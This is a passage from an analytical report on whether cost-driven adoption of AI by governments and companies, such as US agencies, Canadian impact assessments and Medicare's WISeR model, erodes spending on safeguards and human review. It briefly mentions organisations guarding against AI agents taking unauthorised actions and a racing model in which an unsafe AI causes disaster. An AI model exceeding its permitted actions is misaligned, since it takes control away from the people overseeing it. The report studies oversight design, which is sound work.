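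Agencies seldom explain why they reclassify a system. Of the 44 uses that left the top category between 2024 and 2025, 28 moved straight to "not high-impact", and Das and colleagues found that agencies gave no reason for 18 of those. The other 16 moved to a category that requires a written justification. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries in that category. Thirteen uses that agencies had previously thought affected neither rights nor safety moved into the high-impact group.

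Agencies can also classify similar systems differently. Two 2025 entries describe PATTERN, a tool that scores a prisoner's risk of reoffending. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not.

This evidence does not show that agencies reclassify savings projects more often than service projects. If they do, the savings projects left in the high-impact group would tend to be those with stronger safeguards, and a comparison within that group would miss the weaker ones that had been reclassified. Researchers should therefore also compare how often each kind of project leaves the group.

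### What the US records could test

A simple comparison of safeguards by claimed benefit would mostly reflect differences between departments. Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security account for 86% of high-impact uses, and each tends to answer in its own way. Justice, for example, reported that operator training was in progress for every entry that required an answer. Many of the Veterans Affairs uses are medical tools, such as software that helps doctors review colonoscopies, so their main claimed benefit is presumably better care. In the original file, the answers that department left blank could easily make service-quality projects appear to have fewer safeguards than others.

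A better approach would use the later Veterans Affairs answers and compare projects within the same department. Two people could independently identify the main promised benefit in each entry, which should be manageable for a couple of hundred of them.

The sample would still be small. About a third of the 133 uses outside Veterans Affairs report established testing. If a researcher split all 133 into two equal groups by justification, the groups' rates of established testing would have to differ by about 23 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Adding the 90 updated Veterans Affairs entries would help. But if the Justice Department gives the same answer for every use, its entries add almost nothing to a comparison within departments.

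The inventory has a larger sample for testing whether agencies are more willing to drop service projects than cost-saving ones before launch. Das and colleagues matched 1,332 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the 543 that were in development in 2024, agencies had retired 128 (24%) by the next year. If the two kinds of project were roughly equal in number, this sample could detect a difference of about 10 percentage points in their retirement rates.

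Agencies don't have to explain why they retired a project, so some of the 128 may simply have run out of money. Still, this comparison would include both successful and unsuccessful projects, unlike lists of scandals and cancelled systems.

### How Canada scores risk and safeguards

Canada asks about motives more directly. In the version of the questionnaire set out in *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), a project team can tick any of these reasons for automating:

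- reducing a backlog
- improving the quality of decisions
- lowering transaction costs
- doing tasks that people could not finish in a reasonable time
- using innovative approaches
- something else

The team doesn't have to choose a main reason. A later question is about what would happen without the system, and the possible answers include "service costs are too high" and "service quality is not as high". Those two answers closely match the cost-saving and service-quality justifications.

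The rest of the questionnaire produces a risk score and a mitigation score. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions measure risk, for up to 169 points, and 41 measure mitigation, for up to 77. The risk score as a percentage of its maximum sets the impact level. Projects that score up to 25% are at Level 1, up to 50% at Level 2, up to 75% at Level 3, and above 75% at Level 4.

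Duties increase with the level. In recent assessments, reaching Level 2 meant peer review, a public notice and an explanation of each refusal to the person affected. At every level, departments must test and monitor outcomes and tell people how to challenge a decision.

A project that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points gets 15% taken off its risk score, which can lower its level. For example, a project with 48 risk points would score 28%, which is Level 2. If it also had 62 mitigation points, its risk score would fall to about 41 points, or 24%, which is Level 1. The project would then no longer need peer review, because its team had reported good safeguards elsewhere.

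### One benefits programme, assessed twice

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model for employment insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. When new information about a claim arrives, staff may have to recalculate the benefit. Since 2013 this has created about 300,000 work items a year, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic.

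The model predicts whether recalculating an ended or dormant claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it the same. The department can then close the claims where it expects no change and concentrate on the rest. The team gave an existing backlog and lower transaction costs as its motives. It did not tick the option for better decisions, so a researcher would probably code this as a cost-saving project. Claimants could benefit too, because officers would reach underpaid people sooner.

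The project scored 30 for risk, which put it at Level 1. It scored 29 for mitigation, out of about 45 points on that version of the form. It had a recourse process, and staff could override the model. But the team consulted nobody outside government and had no way to collect user feedback, and the system could not produce reasons for its predictions.

Staff also recalculate a random sample of the claims that the model predicts will not change. This is probably the project's most valuable safeguard, because it can reveal errors that no claimant would notice, but none of the mitigation questions covers it. Questions about the audit trail, the system's record of its decisions, are worth 12 points in total, while having a recourse process is worth two.

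Recourse may not help much here. An officer will recalculate a closed claim if the claimant asks, but a Level 1 project doesn't have to notify anyone, so a person whose old claim was closed by mistake may have no reason to ask.

The model's accuracy is also hard to judge. The department reports that the model correctly identifies claims with no change 90% of the time. In an assessment of an earlier model for the same task, Employment and Social Development Canada estimated that a recalculation has around a 10% chance of changing anything. The 90% figure may therefore have the same weakness as Revenue NSW's, since closing every claim unread would also be right about 90% of the time. The model may be much better than that, depending on how the department calculated its figure, but neither assessment includes the method.

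The earlier assessment covered a model the department used only once, on older claims. It estimated that claimants wrongly denied an increase would lose a median of C$300 and an average of C$900. If the department wrongly closed 10% of 100,000 claims and half of those claimants were owed money, 5,000 people would lose a total of C$4.5 million, based on the average loss. The other half of the errors would be overpayments the government never recovered, so the department also has a financial reason to keep checking the model.

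| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the form | 0.9.1 | 0.10.0 |
| Motives | Backlog | Backlog, lower transaction costs |
| Intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation | Yes | No |
| Risk score | 27 | 30 |
| Impact level | 2 | 1 |
| Peer review and public notice | Required | Not required |
| Mitigation score | 27 | 29 |
| Estimated loss to an underpaid claimant | C$300 median, C$900 average | Not given |

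The risk score went up but the impact level went down, presumably because the newer form had a higher maximum score. The project with a cost motive had fewer duties because of this change in scoring, but a researcher could wrongly attribute the difference to the motive.

The newer form calls for more explanation, but the team didn't always provide it. The team used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to answer six questions, including one on why the effect on people's rights would be small. It also answered that there were no trade-offs between claimants' interests and the programme's goals.

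### Work permits and late pay

Other Canadian projects show that an efficiency motive can coexist with fairly good safeguards. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), describes the department's system for sorting work permit applications, which uses rules written by staff rather than machine learning. The department wanted to address its backlog, innovate and use resources more efficiently.

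The system can determine that a simple application meets the eligibility rules, but it can't refuse one or recommend refusal. Officers handle the complicated cases and make every final decision. This saves the department time on easy approvals without automating any refusals, and the hypothetical benefits agency could consider the same approach. The sorting could still influence how officers see the harder applications, so the department trains them to ignore it and checks whether they agree with the system's approvals.

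This project scored 35 for mitigation, six points more than the later employment insurance model. It had a recourse process and a way to collect feedback, and the department consulted academics, immigration lawyers and unions. But the department may have taken this extra care because the project was at Level 2, with a risk score of 52, or because of what it described as very high stakes or intense public scrutiny.

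A payroll project had a service-quality motive but no recourse process. Public Services and Procurement Canada's (PSPC's) *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers an AI assistant for the department's staff, who are still working through errors left by the Phoenix payroll system. The team ticked the backlog, better decisions and innovation as its reasons for the project. It planned to consult unions and collect user feedback, but did not plan a way for public servants to challenge the results.

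The project lost only two points for having no recourse process, and its mitigation score of 37 was still high enough to cut its risk score from 54 to 46. However, the assistant only advises staff, who make the decisions, and the team was still designing it with made-up data. The team's answers described plans, so the finished system could be better or worse.

### A fairer test of motives

These four assessments can't show whether motives predict mitigation, because all four teams ticked clearing a backlog as a motive, while only one ticked lower transaction costs and only one ticked better decisions. Clearing a backlog is also hard to classify as a cost-saving or service-quality motive, since it can mean fewer hours of staff time, shorter waits for the public, or both.

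IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, lists seven impact assessments that the department had published by December 2023. The Open Government Portal has others, including one for veterans' disability benefits, and provides some in a machine-readable format.

A researcher could classify a project as cost-saving if its team ticked only lower transaction costs, and as service-quality if the team ticked only better decisions. If the team ticked neither, the researcher might be able to classify the project by the team's answer about what would happen without the system. Projects with both motives should form a separate group.

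The researcher should then divide each mitigation score by the maximum for that version of the form and compare projects whose risk scores were similar before any deduction. Comparing projects within each impact level would distort the result, because a high mitigation score can lower a project's level. The projects should also be at the same stage and, ideally, in the same department.

Outside consultation, user feedback and recourse should each be compared separately, because the audit trail counts for much more in the total score. Even then, the test would show only whether projects justified by cost savings report fewer safeguards, not whether they spend less on them.

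### Registers seldom ask about appeals

Canada also has a federal register of 409 AI systems, which is much less detailed than the assessments. An earlier study of the register, summarised by Das and colleagues, found that it emphasises technical capabilities and efficiency and includes little about how staff use their judgement, what training they get or how they deal with uncertain results. Readers can often find out why a department wanted a system but not how anyone checks it.

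A comparison of registers across 72 countries found that they have similar fields for describing each system but rarely have fields for appeals, risks or outside evaluation. The US inventory is unusual in having fields for all three, although they aren't required for most entries. In most countries, a researcher would find it easier to count projects justified by efficiency than projects that let people appeal.

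Registers also make it hard to track change over time. The public US files have no ID numbers that carry over from year to year, so Das and colleagues had to match entries mainly by title. Agencies had to answer questions about appeals in both 2024 and 2025 for only 26 of the 1,332 matched uses, and for nine of those they answered in the first year but left the second blank. If agencies gradually cut their safeguards to protect a promised saving, these records would be very unlikely to show it.

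Canada plans to release a second version of its AI register by the end of 2026. The government could make it much easier to test whether a project's justification predicts its safety spending by giving each system a permanent number and asking departments to report the system's main promised benefit and their yearly spending on evaluation, monitoring and redress.

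## Cost-driven adoption of advanced AI

Companies don't publish records like those of the US and Canadian governments, so most of the evidence on why they adopt AI and how they check it comes from surveys and interviews. That evidence only weakly supports the idea that companies seeking savings spend less on safety. The falling price of AI is a better reason to expect problems, because the cost of having people check it is not falling too.

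### What companies want from AI

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports on the consultancy's May and June 2026 survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries. It defines "high performers" as the 6% of respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and call its effect significant. About 80% of both high performers and other respondents said their organisations wanted efficiency from AI. Most high performers said theirs also wanted growth or innovation. High performers were much more likely than other respondents to be working on certain risks, such as AI systems taking unauthorised actions.

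This fits the idea that organisations wanting only savings take less care, but the evidence is weak. High performers were more than twice as likely as others to spend over 15% of their technology budget on AI, and more than three times as likely to be expanding their use of AI agents in most parts of the business. They therefore had more money for safety and more that could go wrong. Growth is also different from better service, since a company can pursue growth by launching an untested product. Finally, respondents reported only whether their organisation was working on a risk, which could mean anything from one meeting to a team of fifty.

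A fairer comparison would leave out the high performers. Among the other 94%, McKinsey could compare organisations whose only goal was efficiency with those that also had other goals, at similar levels of AI spending.

The survey also shows that expected savings can be unreliable. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Companies that had already budgeted for those cuts would have needed to find the money elsewhere, and might have spent less on checking as a result.

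Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of industry staff who work on the fairness, safety or transparency of AI. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Staff often had to test for bias within deadlines and budgets that product teams had set, so they tested superficially. Startups had even less capacity for this work than large technology companies.

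Almost any team will tell an interviewer that it needs more people, so the number of studies is weaker evidence than it seems. The review is more useful on how these teams win resources. They look for tools that make the work quicker, argue that it protects long-term profit and reputation, point to customers who are asking for it, or cite regulations. Most of these arguments present harm to other people as a cost or benefit to the company. But Deng and colleagues also found that staff in the studies thought appeals to profit tended to produce superficial compliance. A safety team that wins its budget by promising financial returns may also lose it if those returns don't appear.

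Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in similar jobs. Managers could take some steps on their own, such as reviewing their team's work or protecting private data, but audits, bias tests and delayed launches needed the organisation's backing. Some practices were up to 14 times more likely where leaders were committed to responsible AI. If that figure is an odds ratio, as is usual with the researchers' method, it could mean a rise from 20% of managers to 78%. That is still a big difference, but some of it may arise because managers who take safety seriously choose to work for leaders who do.

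So the checks that cost the most are the ones that depend on senior managers, who usually also set the savings target.

### When checking is nearly the whole cost

Suppose an insurer decides a million claims a year. An AI system recommends a decision for $0.50 a claim, and a person reviews every recommendation for $6. The insurer spends $6.5 million a year, 92% of it on review. If the AI's price falls to $0.05 a claim, the insurer spends $6.05 million, 99% of it on review.

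After that, even a free AI would save only another $50,000. If the finance director asks for a 10% cut, or $605,000, at least $555,000 has to come from review. At $6 per review, that means letting more than 92,000 claims through unreviewed.

Cutting review is sometimes reasonable. Suppose the AI gets 1% of claims wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those errors. The insurer pays $6 million to catch 8,000 errors, or $750 each. If a newer AI gets only 0.1% wrong, the same review costs $7,500 per error caught, and the insurer could probably protect customers better by spending the money on something else. The important measure is the safety margin, the gap between the checking a system gets and the minimum needed to keep its errors tolerable. This margin can grow even as safety spending falls, if the AI improves quickly enough.

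An insurer's finance director can see the cost of review on any invoice, but can't see the error rate unless somebody measures it. Under pressure, the insurer may cut review because the AI got cheaper, when the only good reason is that the AI got better. AI often gets cheaper and better at the same time, which makes the mistake easy to miss.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the model in which firms bear only a fraction of the social cost of their agents' failures, describes this as a general problem. The cost of automating a task falls with the cost of computing, but the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human time and experience. So the gap grows between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check. The supply of good reviewers may also shrink, because people learn to spot mistakes by doing the junior work that companies are now automating. In the insurer's case,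 the $6 could rise while other costs fall.

### Using AI to check AI

A second AI could check each claim for another $0.05 and flag 3% of them for a person to review. The table compares this with the alternatives, assuming the first AI gets 10,000 claims wrong and human reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost | Share spent on checking | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
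| AI at $0.50, people review every claim | $6.50 million | 92% | 2,000 |
| AI at $0.05, people review every claim | $6.05 million | 99% | 2,000 |
| AI at $0.05, people review half the claims | $3.05 million | 98% | 6,000 |
| AI at $0.05, a second AI checks every claim, people review 30,000 flagged claims and 10,000 others | $0.34 million | 85% | 2,000 to 6,000 |
| AI at $0.05, no checks | $0.05 million | 0% | 10,000 |

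The second AI cuts the cost of checking by 94%, and in the best case it leaves no more errors than full human review. If cheap checks work this well, even an organisation that cares little about harm may buy some. In the formal model of safety spending, an organisation that takes only a tenth of the harm into account buys no checks, but it would spend about £0.7 million on them if each pound spent were twice as effective.

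The range in the table, from 2,000 errors to 6,000, depends on whether the two AI systems make the same mistakes. Systems trained on similar data may misread a claim in the same way. Both may also be working from an incomplete file, such as one with a missing medical letter, which greater intelligence would not fix. If both systems tend to miss the same errors, the insurer will see very few flags and may conclude that everything is fine.

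That is why the arrangement has people re-decide a random sample of 10,000 claims that the second AI did not flag. They should find about 20 errors if the two systems fail independently and about 60 if they don't, a difference that is easy to detect. The sample costs $60,000, or 1% of the cost of reviewing every claim, so an insurer can't credibly say it is too expensive.

The sample measures errors but corrects hardly any of them. Thousands of customers would still have a wrong decision that only an appeal could correct.

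### Medicare's payments for denied requests

Medicare's Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, links vendors' income directly to savings. It began on 1 January 2026 in six US states and is due to run through 2031. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, assigned a technology company to each state. The companies use tools such as AI to review requests for treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections in the spine.

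Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a vendor earns nothing for approving a request. For a denial that stands, CMS works out the payment as

average Medicare spending on the treatment × (1 − share of such claims already denied in 2025) × 25% × quality multiplier

If Medicare usually spends $1,000 on the treatment and denied 5% of claims for it in 2025, the vendor earns $237.50. The quality multiplier is 100% for good scores and 90% for the worst, so a vendor with the worst scores still earns $213.75. The American Hospital Association called the arrangement "a perverse incentive" in a letter quoted by HFMA, a trade body for hospital finance staff. The letter put the vendors' share at 10–20%, which is lower than the rate in the current guide.

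By contrast, CMS reimburses Medicare's usual contractors for the cost of their reviews, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). CMS therefore pays for similar work in two ways, and a researcher could compare how often independent clinicians overturn each kind of reviewer's denials, although the treatments under review differ.

WISeR has many more safeguards than Robodebt or MiDAS had. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a licensed clinician must review every denial, doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and CMS audits the decisions. A vendor loses its payment if the patient or doctor wins an appeal. It gets only one payment per patient for each treatment and must pay to handle resubmissions. CMS can also withhold payments or end the contract.

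These rules contradict the prediction that a project meant to save money will be checked only for errors that cost it money. They require human review of denials, which hurt patients, but not of approvals, which might waste Medicare's money. However, the reviewing clinician works for the vendor, which earns money if the denial stands.

The payment rule also lets a vendor keep its fee for a wrongful denial that the patient accepts, because the vendor loses the fee only when somebody challenges the denial successfully. Vendors also have an incentive to keep doctors from becoming exempt from review, since they earn nothing from exempt doctors. Doctors are exempt for at least a year if they submit at least ten requests and the vendor approves 90% of them. If a doctor has submitted ten requests and had one denied, a second denial keeps that doctor under review. There is no evidence that any vendor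 has exploited this.

Results from the first year are mixed. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) describes a study by Neprash and Barnett in JAMA. Over six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states, and the other targeted treatments fell by about 20%. Use of treatments that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, so WISeR probably caused the drop. The effect faded in the second quarter. The data included patients who were not on Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

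According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, the study can't determine whether patients needed the care they went without. The problem with the scheme is that the fall in treatment is easy to count and triggers payments, but nobody yet knows how much of it was harmful.

Most of what the public knows about the vendors' conduct comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Cohen (*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, 2026) says the records show widespread delays and reports of harm to patients. Terzo (*His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, 2026) counts 5,944 denials. That count means little unless we know how many of the denials were wrong.

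Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days against a three-day limit. The Arizona vendor had sent no letters. CMS also told the Washington vendor that its denials followed patterns that "raise questions". The New Jersey vendor took responsibility for its backlog, and the Arizona vendor blamed technical problems and a late start.

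CMS was clearly monitoring the vendors, and it acted within weeks. But most of the problems it caught were easy to see, such as missing letters and a website that didn't open on time. The delays also look more like the result of a rushed launch than an attempt to deny care, since a vendor earns nothing from a case it hasn't decided. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a proposal to repeal WISeR. The law that currently funds it expires on 11 December 2026.

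The sums involved may be modest. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, KFF expects a small effect in the first year because few patients use these treatments. Most of the spending is on skin substitutes for wounds, and rising prices have driven much of the growth in that category.

### Targets and forecasts

Some companies reward the use of AI itself. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Employees who repeatedly fell short faced a fine of about 2% of monthly pay. Among employees who used the assistant, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Nearly a third of the queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

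The company later lowered the target to 100, and its branches switched at different times, so the researchers could compare them. Lowering the target cut queries by 30%, but about 90% of the lost queries were repeated or off-task, and useful queries hardly changed. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. The time saved seems too small to explain the whole increase, since the average employee sent 29 fewer queries a month, perhaps an hour's work. But the queries had piled up at the end of the month, when salespeople may also have been trying to close deals.

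The study did not measure safety spending, but its lesson applies to human review. If an insurer requires each reviewer to approve or reject 80 claims a day, reviewers can meet the quota without checking the claims. If the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who always agrees with it will look both fast and accurate. Mixing in test claims with known errors would expose such reviewers. If one claim in 200 were a test, the insurer would pay $30,000 a year for 5,000 extra reviews.

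National forecasts can create pressure on a much larger scale. In January 2025 the UK government estimated that better technology could save the public sector £45 billion a year. Connected by Data was told that about £36 billion of this would come from workforce productivity. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told MPs the total was huge given how much public spending goes on salaries and infrastructure, according to Fudzilla's *UK’s £45bn AI savings claim torn to shreds in parliament* (2025).

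In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that a single productivity estimate can drive spending decisions worth billions of pounds, as Eichler reports. The institute's earlier work on transcription tools shows how such an estimate could weaken checks. It found that professionals varied widely in how long they spent checking AI transcripts, according to the Global Government Forum. Suppose a tool saves a social worker 30 minutes of typing. Someone who checks the transcript for 5 minutes has a net saving of 25 minutes, while someone who checks for 20 minutes saves 10. If a council budgets for a saving of 25 minutes, the more careful social worker will look unproductive.

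The institute wants forecasts to give ranges and organisations to track error rates and service quality from the start, according to Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings*. A range would help here because a council that budgeted for the low end, 10 minutes, could give everyone time to check properly.

### Competition between developers

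The companies that build AI face a different pressure from the organisations that use it, because they compete to build it first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

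A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. To overtake a leader that has chosen s, the follower must accept a safety level of just under s − Δ. It will do so only if it prefers this to losing, which means

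s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, capped at 1. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and enmity (e) of 0.5, s is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 80%.

In this model, a team's lead limits how much safety it can maintain. More enmity between teams can make disaster more likely, and so can more teams, because they tend to shorten the lead. More surprisingly, information also adds to the danger. Teams may be more cautious when they don't know exactly where they stand, because they can't cut safety to just what the race requires.

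The model assumes that one winner takes everything and that greater safety always means less speed. Neither assumption fits an insurer that uses AI to decide claims, since its rivals will stay in business. A benefits agency has no rivals, and the pressure on it comes from the finance department. The model is a better fit for vendors bidding for a contract, because only one may win. Minimum accuracy scores would stop those vendors from sacrificing safety to beat one another.

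Developers do sometimes accept a delay. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, so the delay gives competitors time to catch up. Under the theoretical model, accepting a delay is probably easier for a developer that has a comfortable lead or doesn't greatly mind a rival winning. One company's announcement is weak evidence about the whole industry, and a reputation for caution may also help win customers.

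A developer's safety work benefits everyone who uses its model, but it can't replace checks by the organizations that adopt it. Anthropic can test whether a model follows instructions, but it can't easily discover that an insurer's instructions misstate the policy, or that claimants with old addresses never get their letters. An adopter under pressure to save money might cite the developer's care as a reason to cut its own reviewers.

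### Protecting the money for checks

One remedy is to set aside a budget for checking that managers can't spend on anything else. This would help with the problem Deng and colleagues describe, where product teams control the time and money for safety work. How the organisation sets the amount also matters. If the insurer reserved a sum equal to 20% of what it pays for AI, the fall in price from $0.50 to $0.05 would cut the reserve from $100,000 to $10,000, which would pay for fewer than 1,700 reviews.

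Reviewing a fixed number of randomly chosen decisions is safer, because the number doesn't shrink when the AI gets cheaper. The insurer could also use the results to judge when it can safely cut other kinds of review. But paying for review isn't enough to make managers act on the results. Robodebt's departments paid for outside legal advice and a consultants' report, and neither stopped the scheme. Someone outside the project should therefore choose the sample and publish the error rate. This requirement would fit well among the practices that US agencies must already adopt for high-impact AI.

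Another remedy is to include the cost of errors in the budget case. If a wrong decision costs a customer $500 on average, full human review prevents $4 million of harm at a cost of $6 million, which is hard to justify. The second AI, with its flagged claims and random sample, prevents between $2 million and $4 million of harm for $290,000. Counting the cost of errors may therefore justify fewer human reviews than safety advocates want, but far more checking than a savings target would allow.

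The weakness of this approach is that harm to customers, unlike the savings, usually isn't a cash cost. A finance department can therefore accept the estimate of harm, approve the project and still demand the full saving. The estimate needs to affect somebody's budget, for example through a charge for each decision that an independent reviewer overturns.

Liability does this most directly, but the penalty has to allow for the errors that nobody catches. WISeR takes back the vendor's fee when an appeal succeeds, which only returns the vendor to where it started. Suppose a fraction p of wrongful denials is overturned. Leaving aside the cost of review, an extra penalty removes the profit from wrongful denials only if it is at least

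fee × (1 − p) / p

If patients overturn one wrongful denial in ten, the penalty must be nine times the fee, or about $2,140 on a fee of $237.50. If random audits raised that share to one in two, a penalty equal to the fee would be enough. Better monitoring makes liability cheaper and fairer, since a vendor doesn't face a large fine for an honest mistake. A simpler option for WISeR would be for CMS to pay vendors for their reviews, as it pays its usual contractors, and stop rewarding denials.

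Any protected budget should include appeals, because they become the largest cost left to cut once AI does most of the checking. If 2% of the insurer's customers appeal and each appeal costs $50 to handle, appeals cost $1 million a year. That is about three times the combined cost of both AI systems and all the human review in the cheapest arrangement with checks.
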